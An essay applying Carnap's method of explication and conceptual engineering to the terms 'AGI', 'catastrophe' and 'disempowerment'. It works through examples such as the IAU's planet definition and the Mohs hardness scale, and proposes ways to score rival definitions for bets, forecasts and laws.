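# Defining AGI, catastrophe and disempowerment precisely: Carnapian explication and conceptual engineering

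## What explication is and why these terms need it

Explication is a method of replacing a vague term with a more exact one that serves a stated purpose better. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap named the method in 1945 and described it most fully in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), though scientists had worked this way long before. Much of the argument about the risks of artificial intelligence depends on three terms that have no agreed exact meaning: artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability; catastrophe; and disempowerment, roughly people's loss of control over their own future.

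Suppose that in 2026 two people, Ruth and Omar, bet on the claim "AGI by 2030". When 2030 comes, the best AI system does the desk work of four in five occupations as well as a competent professional. But it cannot fix a pipe, and it needs thousands of worked examples to learn a trade that an apprentice learns in a month. Ruth and Omar agree on all these facts. Ruth says that AGI has arrived and that Omar owes her the money, but Omar says that it has not arrived. They disagree about which facts would make the claim true, which neither of them specified in 2026, so no further experiment on the system would settle the bet.

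### Carnap's method

Carnap faced the same problem with "probability" and "degree of confirmation", which scientists used every day without an exact definition. He called the given concept, or the word for it, the *explicandum*, and the more exact concept proposed to replace it the *explicatum*. Österblom (2025) notes in *Broadening Explication* that Carnap first writes of transforming an inexact concept into an exact one, then corrects himself and writes of replacing it. The correction matters because replacement involves two concepts, and a claim that is true when made with one may be false when made with the other.

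Explication begins with an informal clarification. Someone explicating "salt" might say that he means the stuff in the kitchen, not the chemist's much wider class of compounds. That remark only identifies the meaning he wants to make precise, and "sodium chloride" is a proposed precise definition of it.

Carnap thought it made no good sense to ask whether a proposed explication is right or wrong. "What is the product of 3 and 5?" has a right answer because the question is exact, and so does the question of what happens when a current goes through water. A problem of explication starts from an inexact concept, so there is no clear-cut answer for the proposal to match. We can ask only whether the proposal is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* adds that several explicata of one explicandum can coexist, each for its own context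 or purpose.

Once people have adopted a definition, the claims they make with it are true or false in the ordinary way. If Ruth and Omar had agreed to count as AGI any system that does the desk work of three-quarters of occupations, it would be a fact that Ruth had won. Omar could still object that the definition was a bad one for the bet, but not that it was false.

### The four criteria

Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria, each a matter of degree. It should be similar enough to the explicandum that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old concept. It should be exact, meaning that explicit rules, such as a definition, govern its use and connect it to a system of other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning useful for stating many general truths (empirical laws for an empirical concept, theorems for a logical one). It should also be as simple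 as the other three criteria permit, both in its definition and in the laws stated with it. Österblom takes simplicity to matter only when candidates do equally well on everything else.

Carnap allowed the explicatum to differ from the old concept more than that concept's vagueness makes necessary. "Close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted," he wrote, and his main example was the concept of fish.

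Carnap supposed that before zoology, "fish" meant roughly an animal that lives in water, so people who called a whale a fish were using the word correctly. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one that excludes whales and seals: a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water and has gills throughout life. Carnap called the new concept *piscis* to keep the two apart. In *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of the chapter, Carnap (1968) denies that zoology thereby refuted an old opinion about whales. The zoologists changed a rule of language, although factual discoveries motivated them.

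Carnap also imagines an alternative concept, *piscis\**, which is defined just as exactly as piscis but still includes whales and seals, and is therefore much closer to ordinary speech. Zoologists chose piscis, although it is less similar to the ordinary concept, because it is more fruitful. The animals it covers share many further properties, whereas animals that live in water have little else in common. If we learn that an unfamiliar creature is a piscis, for example, we also learn how it breathes. Österblom doubts that piscis\* would be as exact, since a definition such as "animal that lives in the sea" leaves many unclear cases, such as animals that spend only part of their time there. If he is right, piscis was the more exact concept as well as the more fruitful one, and the example is weaker evidence that fruitfulness alone can outweigh similarity.

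Carnap never said precisely what exactness is, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*, he looked favourably on a proposal by the philosopher Arne Naess. On this proposal, an expression U is more precise than an expression T if and only if the admissible interpretations of U form a non-empty proper subset of those of T. Every reading of U is then also a reading of T, and T has at least one more. By that test, piscis is not a more precise version of "fish", because every admissible reading of the old word included whales. Some explications therefore give a term a new reading instead of narrowing its existing ones. A claim that was true in the old sense, such as "whales are fish", can then be false in the new sense without anyone having made a mistake.

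Carnap's other long example concerns heat. He called "warm" a classificatory concept because it sorts things into a few kinds. "Warmer than" is comparative, and temperature is quantitative because it assigns numbers. Each step allows finer descriptions and, more important to Carnap, more comprehensive laws. Similarity requires only that, in most cases, a body that feels warmer than another also has the higher temperature. A moderately heated room feels warmer to someone who comes in from the cold than it did when they came in earlier from an overheated room, even if the thermometer shows no change or a slight fall. People now trust the thermometer and say "I thought it was warmer, but I was mistaken", which shows how much the scientific concept has changed the everyday use of "warmer".

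Carnap also did not require that people be able to feel every difference in temperature. Two bodies can feel the same and differ by a fraction of a degree. Physicists could have stayed closer to the explicandum by defining temperature so that bodies have the same temperature whenever nobody feels a difference. But A may feel the same as B, and B the same as C, while A feels cooler than C. "Same temperature" would then not be transitive, and the laws of heat would become much more complicated. Carnap judged the actual concept to be simpler, both in how people measure it and in the laws they state with it.

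Even an exactly defined quantity can fail, however. Carnap mentions quantities in psychology that researchers had defined exactly, by fully describing the tests, and then dropped because they found no laws connecting the scores with anything else. He thought a comparison might still be possible when a quantity fails. If physicists had been able to see mercury expand and shrink but not measure by how much, they would have had no concept of temperature, but they could still have used the mercury to define "warmer". Similarly, people who cannot agree on a score at which a system becomes generally intelligent may still agree that one system is more general than another.

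### The planet case

The 2006 definition of "planet" illustrates the whole procedure. Astronomers recognised nine planets but had no binding definition of the word, so when they found similar bodies orbiting the Sun, they could not say whether these were planets too. The members of the International Astronomical Union (IAU) then defined a planet as a celestial body that (a) orbits the Sun, (b) has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and (c) "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit".

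Eight of the nine planets kept their status. Pluto fails condition (c) because it shares its region with many other icy bodies, so the IAU put it in a new class, dwarf planets. The vote reclassified Pluto without adding to what astronomers knew about it. The new class also included Eris, a body beyond Neptune whose discovery was announced only the year before, and Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt.

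The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a simple and largely unproblematic explication, and it does well on Carnap's criteria. It preserves most of the clear cases, and it replaces a list of names with three conditions that astronomers can check for any newly discovered body. Its defenders also argue that condition (c) is somewhat fruitful because it separates bodies that dominate their region from those that belong to a belt, a distinction that reflects how each kind formed.

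Alan Stern, who led NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto, objected that asteroids share the orbits of Earth and Jupiter, so on a strict reading neither planet has cleared its neighbourhood. He also complained that only a small fraction of the world's astronomers had voted. His first objection concerns exactness, since "cleared" has no stated threshold and astronomers who apply the condition have to supply one. The second concerns who may change a word that everybody uses, which none of Carnap's four criteria addresses. The definition, as worded, is also limited to the solar system, because condition (a) names the Sun. That limit was acceptable for the IAU's purpose, but would not be for someone who borrowed the definition for another.

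### Vagueness and ambiguity

"Planet" was mainly vague. A word is vague when ordinary use doesn't settle whether it applies in borderline cases. A word is ambiguous when it has several senses, as "true" has in "a true statement" and "a true friend". The simplest test is to have both parties to a dispute say which sense they mean. If the dispute then ends, the word was ambiguous. If it continues, the cause may be vagueness or a real disagreement about the facts.

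Resolving ambiguity also requires choosing one sense of a term, whereas resolving vagueness requires drawing a line between the cases it covers and those it doesn't. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, ties the choice of sense to clarification, the first step of Carnap's procedure, which starts with a word that may be ambiguous and picks out one way of using it. Only the resulting concept is the explicandum proper, which the explicatum then replaces.

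Carnap knew from his own work what happens to people who skip the choice. A scientist who says that evidence E confirms hypothesis H may mean that H is now likely, or that E has made H likelier than it was. In symbols, with P(H) for the probability of H before the evidence and P(H | E) for its probability given the evidence, the absolute sense is

P(H | E) > t, for some fixed threshold t,

and the incremental sense is

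P(H | E) > P(H).

Evidence can confirm a hypothesis in one sense and not the other. If t is 0.7, evidence that lowers a hypothesis's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 confirms it absolutely but not incrementally, while evidence that raises another's from 0.01 to 0.05 confirms it only incrementally. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that plausible-looking assumptions about confirmation together imply the absurd result that every statement confirms every other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some of those assumptions hold for absolute confirmation and others for incremental confirmation, so the paradox disappears once the two are distinguished. Carnap had confused them in parts of his 1950 book, as he acknowledged in the preface to the second edition.

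AGI, catastrophe and disempowerment are each both ambiguous and vague. Ruth was thinking of the work a system can do at a desk. Omar was thinking of any work a person can do, or perhaps of how fast a system learns. That is ambiguity, and labels would have exposed it. But suppose they had settled on desk work. They would still have had to say how many occupations are enough and how good "competent" is, and usage supplies no number. (Even "by 2030" has two senses, before the year begins and before it ends.)

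"Catastrophe" can mean an event that kills very many people. It can also mean the permanent loss of most of what humanity might have achieved, which could in principle happen with few deaths. Even in the first sense, ordinary usage doesn't fix whether the threshold is ten thousand deaths or ten million. This creates the same danger Hempel described. A writer can support a probability of catastrophe with evidence about events on the scale of a bad epidemic, then draw a conclusion that follows only if the word means extinction.

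"Disempowerment" could mean that people lose the legal right to decide, or that they keep the right but their decisions no longer make any difference. It could apply to humanity as a whole or to nearly everyone except a few owners of machines. On any of these readings, influence comes in degrees, so a definition has to specify how much of it people must lose to count as disempowered.

Some vague words don't need explication. In *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, Schroeder and Preston (2019) consider a machine that turns one person into two indiscernible copies. Nobody knows whether both would be the original person, but they think this is no defect in the concept of personal identity, because the concept suits the needs people actually have. That seems right, and it is a good reason to leave "AGI" vague in conversation. But people need a definite verdict to settle a bet, apply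 a law that takes effect when a system crosses a threshold, or score a forecast.

### From explication to conceptual engineering

Using explication for bets and legislation goes beyond the theoretical uses Carnap chiefly had in mind. Philosophers now use the term conceptual engineering for assessing and deliberately improving concepts for any purpose, and Brun treats explication as the branch that serves theory. Sally Haslanger's work on gender and race, which seeks the concepts that would best help people fight injustice, is a standard example from outside that branch. Österblom stays closer to Carnap but argues that science has aims besides discovering laws, so fruitfulness has to cover more, and he tries out his revised criteria on the concept *democratic*. Explicating AGI, catastrophe and disempowerment requires some widening of this kind, because hardly anyone wants these terms for stating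 scientific laws. The wider method still faces P. F. Strawson's objection that replacing a concept changes the subject.

For each of the three terms, the task then has four steps, and the order matters.

1. Settle which sense of the word the explicatum is to replace, and for what purpose.
2. Score the candidate definitions on the criteria, and compare what a claim made with each of them rules out with what the vague claim ruled out.
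3. Decide what to do with the old word. Zoologists kept "fish" for the new concept and astronomers kept "planet", whereas physicists set "temperature" beside "warm".
4. Keep the new definition fixed, so that a claim made in 2026 still means the same when someone checks it in 2030.

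## Settling which sense of the word is to be replaced, and for what purpose

People who use an ambiguous word often believe that it has only one meaning. Carnap (1955) wrote in *Statistical and Inductive Probability* that practically all scientists, when asked, say that "probability" always means the same thing in science. But when they have to state that meaning, most describe the concept of mathematical statistics, and a minority describe a different, non-statistical one. Each group thinks that only its own concept is correct, and neither will give up the word. So there is little point in asking Ruth and Omar whether they agree on what "AGI" means, and they each need to state their own meaning, preferably before they bet.

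### Carnap's clarification and Brun's recipe

The remark about kitchen salt is an example of the clarification that Carnap said should come before any definition. An explicator can also give examples of uses he does and does not intend. This clarification cannot be exact, but it has to make the meaning "at least practically clear", and Carnap warned that discussion would otherwise be futile.

According to Brun, besides choosing a sense, the explicator should name the system of concepts that the new concept will join and state what the new concept is for. This includes saying which functions of the old concept the new one must keep and which of the old concept's problems it should fix. From all this, the explicator derives conditions that a good definition must meet, and only then proposes a definition and checks it against them.

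Brun's worked example is Friedrich Mohs's hardness scale for minerals. "Hard" can mean resistant to scratching, bending or breaking, and the scale concerns scratching. It is meant to help people identify minerals with a robust and easy test, and this purpose determines most of the conditions the definition must meet. The definition has to cover all minerals, which matters more than precision. It must make diamond harder than most other minerals, and it must not count talc as hard at all. "Harder than" must be transitive (if x is harder than y and y is harder than z, then x is harder than z) and asymmetric (x and y cannot each be harder than the other). The concept isn't needed for explanations. On the resulting definition, x is harder than y if x leaves a visible scratch on y. Brun thinks this definition does very well. Some minerals resist scratching more on one face than on another, but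 the scope and ease of the test outweigh that defect. An engineer choosing a beam cares about bending and would need another definition.

Writing the conditions first allows a definition to fail outright. Carnap denied that an explication can be wrong, but Brun says that any explication of hardness on which diamonds are soft has failed, because it breaks a condition the explicator accepted beforehand. However, the conditions hold only for the stated purpose. Botanists define "berry" so that bananas and aubergines are berries and strawberries are not, which suits botany but not cooking.

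Sometimes an ambiguity appears only when someone tries to write the definition. In their 1953 work on the amount of information in a statement, Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote down two plausible conditions on how the amounts in separate statements add up. They found that no single concept could meet both, and concluded that they needed two.

For words that people use mainly in public argument, the work comes to five tasks:

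1. Separate the senses of the word.
2. List clear cases, both of things to which the word applies and of things to which it does not.
3. List borderline cases, which the definition will have to decide.
4. List the conclusions people draw with the word.
5. State the purpose of the new definition.

One function the new concept must preserve is supporting the conclusions people draw from the old one, though Brun does not list this separately. People mostly care whether a machine counts as AGI because they expect something to follow, such as the loss of their jobs. A definition that no longer supports that conclusion does not serve the purpose for which they wanted the word.

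### AGI

In a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, the physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" to mean machines that could take over from human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. About 2002, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel began using the phrase for a kind of research, the attempt to build machines that think, when most of the field was writing programs for single tasks. The journalist Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reported in September 2026 that this community had been small and unfashionable. Goertzel recalled that people thought anyone who talked about real thinking machines was a crank. He and his colleagues expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point", so they treated AGI more as a direction for research than as a threshold.

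Companies now treat AGI as a threshold to cross. When OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, the company suggested that AGI had arrived or was about to. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean a machine far beyond human ability, or when they are really asking whether the machine is conscious. He thinks AGI came with language models. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig argued that it was already here because those models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

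People use "AGI" in at least four senses. *Range* is how many kinds of task a system can do, and *level* is how well it does them compared with people. These vary independently: a pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow range of tasks, whereas the first large language models could do many kinds of task, but clumsily. *Learning* is how little data and effort a system needs to pick up something new. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has this sense in mind when he says that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. He imagines one that is more compact than a human being, has read less and learns better. That would be too strict a test for AGI, since no human being would pass it. *Replacement*, which was Gubrud's sense, is whether an employer or an army can use the system in place of a person. That depends on range, level and learning, but also on price,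 the law and whether customers will accept a machine.

A calculator and a chess engine are clearly not AGI. A machine that could do anything any person can do, and learn new work as fast, would count as AGI for everyone except those who reserve the word for superintelligence or consciousness. The borderline cases are the AI systems people have now. Goertzel uses Astra and finds that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas applies the word to much weaker systems.

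People conclude from "AGI is here" that employers will need far fewer workers, that machines will soon design better machines, or that investors were right to spend trillions. Job losses would follow, if at all, from AI's ability to replace workers, not from the range of tasks it can handle. Someone who accepts Agüera y Arcas's claim that AGI came with language models, and someone else's claim that AGI will end most paid work, cannot combine the two claims because they use "AGI" in different senses.

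For claims about risk, the useful starting point is the range and level of a system's abilities, since the harm it can do and the work it can take over depend on both. Learning needs a separate definition, because a system that lacks an ability today but learns quickly may have it next month, and a definition that lists only present abilities would miss this.

### Catastrophe

"Catastrophe" can mean mass death, the extinction of the human species, or the permanent loss of most of the future's value. The influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions, is a clear case of mass death but not of the other two. Extinction is possible without mass killing, for instance if everyone stopped having children. And if a tyranny took over the world and nobody could ever remove it, humanity might survive for millions of years but lose most of what it could have achieved.

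A plane crash that kills two hundred people is a catastrophe in a newspaper but not in a debate about AI risk. A war that kills a tenth of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild, is mass death but not extinction. The three senses of mass death, extinction and lost value also have different borderline cases. For mass death, one is a slow rise in the death rate that nobody can trace to a single event. For extinction, one is a world in which our descendants have gradually turned themselves into something else. For lost value, one is a world that stays as rich and as unjust as ours for ever. We could not decide this last case with more facts alone, because the answer depends on how good we think the future could have been.

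The choice of sense matters most for the claim that we get no second chance. Governments can study what went wrong in a pandemic and prepare for the next one, but nobody can do that after extinction. An argument that we should not rely on trial and error to learn about AI catastrophes therefore works only if "catastrophe" means extinction or permanent loss. But insurers and hospital planners need a definition that includes mass death.

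Writers on AI already mix these senses. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) use "catastrophic" for the large-scale harms that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list, such as bioterrorism and autonomous warfare. They also use it for the danger, described by David Dalrymple and colleagues, that AI may end the human species or permanently disempower it.

### Disempowerment

The senses of "disempowerment" differ mainly in who loses power. A woman has lost power as an individual if a program has stopped her benefit payments and she can find no official able to restore them. A parliament has lost power as an institution if it still passes laws but the software that runs the ministries no longer carries them out. Humanity has lost power if people could not change the course of events even if they all agreed and acted together.

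A dictator with obedient machines could disempower every parliament and every other person on Earth, while humanity kept control through the dictator. Conversely, people might live comfortably and make all their private choices but no longer be able to affect the planet's direction.

A man who lets a program fill in his tax return, and can take the job back whenever he likes, is not disempowered in any of these senses. A government that has the right to overrule its AI advisers but has not done so for ten years is a harder case. The advice may have been good, or it may be that nobody in the government can still tell when it is bad, in which case the right is of little use.

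The available remedy depends on which sense of "disempowerment" is meant. An individual can use a right of appeal, and voters can reform an institution, but if humanity as a whole has lost control, people have no remedy left. Showing that AI damages elections therefore does not show that the loss is permanent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's example of permanent political disempowerment, in which AI undermines democratic processes, concerns institutions, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues mean the whole species.

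### What the definition is for

Haslanger began her work on gender and race by asking what we want these concepts for. She wanted them for fighting injustice, so in 2000 she proposed that a woman is, roughly, someone who is subordinated in society because people take her body to be female. A queen whom nobody subordinates would not be a woman by this definition. That would be a serious fault in a dictionary definition, but it matters much less in a concept meant for finding and ending subordination.

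Haslanger also distinguishes the *manifest* concept, which people think they are applying, from the *operative* concept, which determines how they apply the word. Musser recalls, for example, that each time AI advanced, as when programs beat people at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart. Researchers may have thought they had a fixed idea of intelligence, but in practice they seem to have applied the word to whatever machines could not yet do. Anyone clarifying a word therefore has to look at how people use it as well as how they explain it.

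A forecaster can work with a proxy, which is an event that is easy to check and usually goes with the one she cares about. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that an AI system will pass some difficult exam by 2030. She thinks AGI 50% likely by then if a system passes and 5% likely if none does. Her probability of AGI by 2030 is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32.

The exam doesn't have to match anyone's idea of AGI, as long as it has a clear result and she states the two conditional probabilities so that people who disagree with her can substitute their own.

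A figure of 32% is no use to two companies with a contract, because they need a yes or a no in every case that might arise, even if one of them stands to gain from a particular answer. Brun discusses a definition of this kind, on which a person is an adult if and only if she is at least eighteen. People don't change much on their eighteenth birthday, but the line lets a court decide who may sign a contract without examining anyone's maturity.

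A government that wants early warning of a catastrophe should accept a definition that also catches many harmless events. Suppose that a false alarm costs C and that a timely alarm prevents a loss of L. If p is the probability that the danger is real, an alarm is worth raising when

pL > (1 − p)C, that is, when p > C / (C + L).

If L is 99 times C, the threshold is one in a hundred, and 99 in 100 alarms raised at that threshold will be false. No company would sign a contract with that error rate. Even warnings can be false only so often before people stop listening, which raises C.

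Researchers who study how fast AI is improving need a definition of AGI that allows for degrees. A yes-or-no definition gives them only one observation, the date on which the answer changed. Ranking systems by generality would give them more, but a ranking doesn't support ratios. For example, the Mohs scale of mineral hardness runs from 1 for talc to 10 for diamond. We can use it to tell which of two minerals is harder, but we can't infer from it that diamond is twice as hard as a mineral of hardness 5. To say that a system's generality doubled in a year, researchers would need a scale that also supports ratios.

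### Conceptual engineering applied to "AI safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply Haslanger's method to the term "AI safety". They think many researchers would agree that AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which makes this broad concept the manifest one. But the operative concept is narrower, because in practice people often reserve the name for work on catastrophic harm from future systems, or for a branch of safety engineering, and treat research on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal.

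They want the concept to explain why the field's typical projects belong together and to help reduce the harm that AI does. They make a good case on the explanatory purpose. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as training a model on human preferences have no special connection with catastrophe. A language model that produces hate speech and one that produces instructions for a bomb both do so because of the text they learned from. A definition that mentions only catastrophe would separate research on these two problems.

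Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the practical purpose by comparing three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects by how much harm of any kind they can be expected to prevent, another counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, and a third accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would probably prevent the most harm, because the others ignore useful projects and experts. They add that under the catastrophic definition, companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. In response to the worry that catastrophic risks would get less attention if every harm counted, they say that work on those risks would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it does not.

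The argument is weakest where it moves from who belongs to the field to how the field ranks its work. A definition of "AI safety" settles which projects count as AI safety, but not which of them a funder should pay for first. The broad community does well in the comparison because Harding and Kirk-Giannini have stipulated that it ranks projects by the harm they prevent. A real community could adopt the broad definition and still rank projects by fashion. A narrow definition need not do any damage either, provided that somebody works on what it leaves out. Zoologists kept studying whales after they stopped classifying them as fish. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that a concept affects harm only indirectly, through decisions about priorities and about whom to consult. They are probably right that a field's name influences those decisions, but their argument depends on how much, which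 is an empirical question about funders and committees.

Their claim that the two kinds of research are continuous also depends on the sense of "catastrophic". They write that many catastrophic risks are scaled-up versions of harms that researchers already study, and their example is damage to democratic processes. This is plausible for the disempowerment of institutions but much less plausible for extinction caused by autonomous systems, and they themselves say that harms from such systems have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

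### Whether to survey usage

An explicator could find out how people use a word by asking them. Shepherd and Justus (2015), in *X-Phi and Carnapian Explication*, want to use experimental philosophy to clarify concepts. Experimental philosophers typically describe carefully written cases to ordinary people and ask whether a concept applies. Shepherd and Justus argue that such studies can show where a concept is vague, whether one word covers several concepts, what biases people's judgements, and which features they treat as central. In one study, people were ambivalent about ascribing pain to systems that were part human and part robot. In another, the order of the cases changed the moral judgements of professional philosophers as well as laypeople. Carnap also proposed, in 1955, testing what a word means by putting possible cases to its users. Shepherd and Justus do not want surveys to dictate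 the result, however, because which features to keep still depends on the aims of the theory.

Jonah Schupbach (2017) supports surveys for another reason. They can show how closely a proposed definition matches the concept people have, which gives the explicator an answer to Strawson's complaint that explication changes the subject.

Pinder (2017), in *Does Experimental Philosophy Have a Role to Play in Carnapian Explication?*, doubts that surveys would improve the preparation much. He argues that explicators start from a theoretical need, build a concept to meet it, and evaluate that new concept. If they know their field, they already know the ambiguities of the old one. Astronomers who wanted to redefine "planet" had to find out which properties the bodies in question shared, and they could not have learned this from a survey of intuitions. Haslanger's main difficulties were also theoretical: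 whether women have anything social in common, and whether any definition would marginalise some of them.

Pinder would instead use surveys to learn which features of a concept its intended users regard as central. An explicator who kept those features would have a better chance of getting them to adopt the new concept, and Pinder counts such uptake as one part of fruitfulness. Philosophers, for example, have proposed several definitions of biological "fitness", but biologists, who measure fitness by counting offspring, have mostly ignored them. Pinder takes this example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher.

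Pinder's doubt about surveys applies less to "AGI" than to "planet". Astronomers have similar training, so a competent one knows how the others use their terms. But AI researchers, investors, legislators and insurers all talk about AGI, and hardly anybody knows how all of them use the term. A survey could therefore reveal senses that an explicator from any one group would miss. Pinder's doubt is still justified when it comes to choosing among those senses, because a survey could not establish which one a treaty or a forecast needs.

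A study of the word "innate" by Paul Griffiths and colleagues (2009), which both sides cite, shows how such a survey might work. They tested three features of a trait: that it is hard to change, that it is common in the species, and that the organism is supposed to have it. They described traits with each of the eight combinations of these features and asked people how strongly they agreed that each trait was innate. The first two features affected the answers more than the third.

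Researchers could do the same for "AGI" by describing eight systems, one for each combination of whether a system can do most desk work, whether it can do physical work, and whether it learns as fast as a person. Agüera y Arcas, Goertzel and Bach would probably disagree about whether several of them are AGI, but three experts are too few to serve as a sample. If legislators and AI researchers disagreed as groups, anyone drafting a law on AGI would know that they couldn't rely on readers to understand the term as intended.

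## Scoring a proposed definition and measuring the content it gains or loses

Suppose Ruth and Omar have settled on a sense of "AGI" that concerns the range and level of a system's abilities. They write twenty scenarios, each a short description of the best AI system that might exist in 2030. They agree that the system is AGI in six scenarios and that it isn't in eight, and they hesitate or disagree about the other six. To keep the arithmetic simple, they give every scenario the same weight.

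Omar proposes definition A, which requires a system to match the best human specialist in every field. It covers four of the six clear cases of AGI and no other systems. It misses the other two clear cases because those systems are only competent at law. Ruth proposes definition B, which requires a system to pass the professional exams in most fields. It covers all six clear cases and five of the borderline ones. It also covers one system that is clearly not AGI, which passes the exams only because its makers trained it on the answers.

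Carnap named the criteria for choosing between such definitions but didn't explain how to measure them. Ruth and Omar can still turn each criterion into a check.

### Similarity

The simplest measure of similarity is the share of clear cases in which the definition preserves the old verdict. Definition A preserves it in 12 of the 14 clear cases (four positive and eight negative), and B in 13 (six positive and seven negative).

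These totals don't show the direction of the mistakes. A leaves out two systems that it should cover, and B covers one that it should leave out. A regulator who wants early warning would prefer B's kind of mistake, but a company that has to pay when AGI arrives would prefer A's. The totals are also easy to inflate. If Omar added a hundred pocket calculators to the list of clear negatives, both definitions would score above 98%. The list should therefore include many clear cases that are close to the boundary.

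Carnap asked that a definition be similar to the concept it replaces in most cases, but he set no minimum. Österblom argues that nobody can judge whether a definition is similar enough without also considering its fruitfulness, since explicators give up some of one to get more of the other.

Counting the cases where the old and new concepts agree isn't always the right way to check their similarity. Mathematicians have defined the natural numbers as sets in several ways, and all of these definitions serve arithmetic equally well even though they pick out different sets. Brun infers that similarity generally depends on whether people can use the new concept for the intended purposes, and Österblom agrees.

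For a term like "AGI", this means checking how many of the old conclusions still follow. Suppose the conclusion that employers will need far fewer office workers would be true in all six clear AGI scenarios and in two borderline ones, both of which B covers. The conclusion still follows under A, because it is true in all four scenarios that A counts as AGI. It no longer follows under B, because it is true in only eight of the twelve scenarios that B counts. A therefore does better on this conclusion, although B does better on clear cases. Ruth and Omar would repeat the check for every conclusion on their list and report the share that still follow under each definition.

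### Exactness

A first measure of exactness is the share of cases that a definition leaves undecided. A and B both decide all twenty cases, although A is much narrower. Österblom uses the philosopher Peter Ludlow's distinction between *sharpening* a term, which means leaving fewer borderline cases, and *narrowing* it, which means applying it to fewer things. According to Ludlow, the 2006 definition of "planet" narrowed the word but did not sharpen it, because "cleared" has no stated threshold.

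In our solar system, the omission does no harm. The astronomer Steven Soter calculated the ratio of each body's mass to the combined mass of everything else in its neighbourhood. The ratio is above 5,000 for each of the eight planets, 0.33 for the largest asteroid, 0.1 for Eris and 0.07 for Pluto, so any threshold between 1 and 5,000 gives the same eight planets. But in a young system, where bodies are still clearing their orbits, there may be no such gap, and astronomers would have to choose a number. Similarly, a definition of AGI could classify every system that exists today but fail to classify next year's. A score for exactness therefore applies only to the cases used to calculate it.

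A definition can also be exact but hard to apply. "Able to do everything that some human being can do" has few borderline cases, but nobody could check it. Österblom treats this as a separate criterion, intersubjectivity, which requires that different people apply the concept in the same way and that each person apply it consistently over time. To test it, Ruth and Omar could have two judges separately apply the definition to the same twenty descriptions.

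Raw agreement between judges can mislead, however. Suppose that each judge classifies four systems as AGI and that they agree about sixteen of the twenty, or 80%. Two people who each picked four systems at random would agree, on average, about

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68,

or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures how far the judges got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement. Here it is

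(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375,

which is not much more than a third of the way.

Using expert judges doesn't solve the problem, because experts can be inconsistent. The philosophers Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck cite evidence that expert radiologists contradict themselves a fifth of the time when they see the same chest X-ray on different days. They think exactness is valuable largely because it guards against such lapses. One of their examples is the economist Orley Ashenfelter's formula for predicting the price a young Bordeaux will fetch at maturity. It uses only the summer temperature, the rain at harvest and the rain of the previous winter, yet it predicts better than the prices of young wines, which depend largely on experts' tasting. Someone applying the formula can't be swayed by a famous label. Ruth and Omar need that protection even more than wine merchants do, because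 each stands to gain from a particular verdict.

The most exact definition of AGI would probably be a score on a named test. Österblom reports that Hempel objected to requiring such definitions throughout science because every new test would then define a new concept. Scientists would end up with many exact concepts and no simple, unified account of what they were studying. Making a definition more exact can therefore make it less fruitful, as well as less similar to the original concept.

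### Fruitfulness and simplicity

Carnap measured a concept's fruitfulness by the number of laws it helps people state. Kitcher objects that this standard comes from physics and suits biology badly, since biologists often aim at something other than laws. He would ask instead whether a concept helps scientists answer significant questions. Pinder proposes a more general standard, on which an explicatum is fruitful insofar as adopting it would help people progress towards the relevant theoretical goals, which he takes to be whichever goals the explicators are pursuing in that explication.

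Pinder applies this to "planet". The IAU had considered a draft definition that did not require a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood, which would have made both Pluto and Eris planets. He says the IAU wanted clearly defined names and a classification that reflects what astronomers now understand. The two versions define the names about equally well, but the final one gives a better classification, because Soter's ratio separates bodies that swept up or scattered nearly everything around them from bodies whose growth stopped early. Pinder concludes that the IAU chose correctly.

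Österblom rejects this approach. He argues that an explicator can aim for a concept that will appear in many laws, as Carnap's criterion requires, but can't work out what to aim for from "progress towards your goals". He also thinks that philosophers had a reason to adopt Carnap's method only because concepts with the features Carnap listed had already succeeded in science. A standard that varies with the explicator's goals lacks that support. On his own version, which is closer to Carnap's but isn't limited to strict laws, a concept is fruitful if it helps people state generalisations or connects with established theories. He points out that social scientists learn a great deal from studying occupations and ethnic groups, although nearly all generalisations about them have exceptions.

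For AGI, catastrophe and disempowerment, Pinder's standard fits better, provided it is extended to cover contracts and legislation as well as theory. But Österblom is right that such a standard gives too little guidance. It is also easy to abuse, since almost anyone can find a goal that their favourite definition serves. The remedy is to write down a test for the purpose before anyone proposes a definition. For a bet, the test could be whether an outsider can use public information to decide within a month who has won. For a law, it could be whether the law would take effect before the harm it is meant to prevent.

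Simplicity only breaks ties, in favour of the definition with fewer conditions and fewer things to measure.

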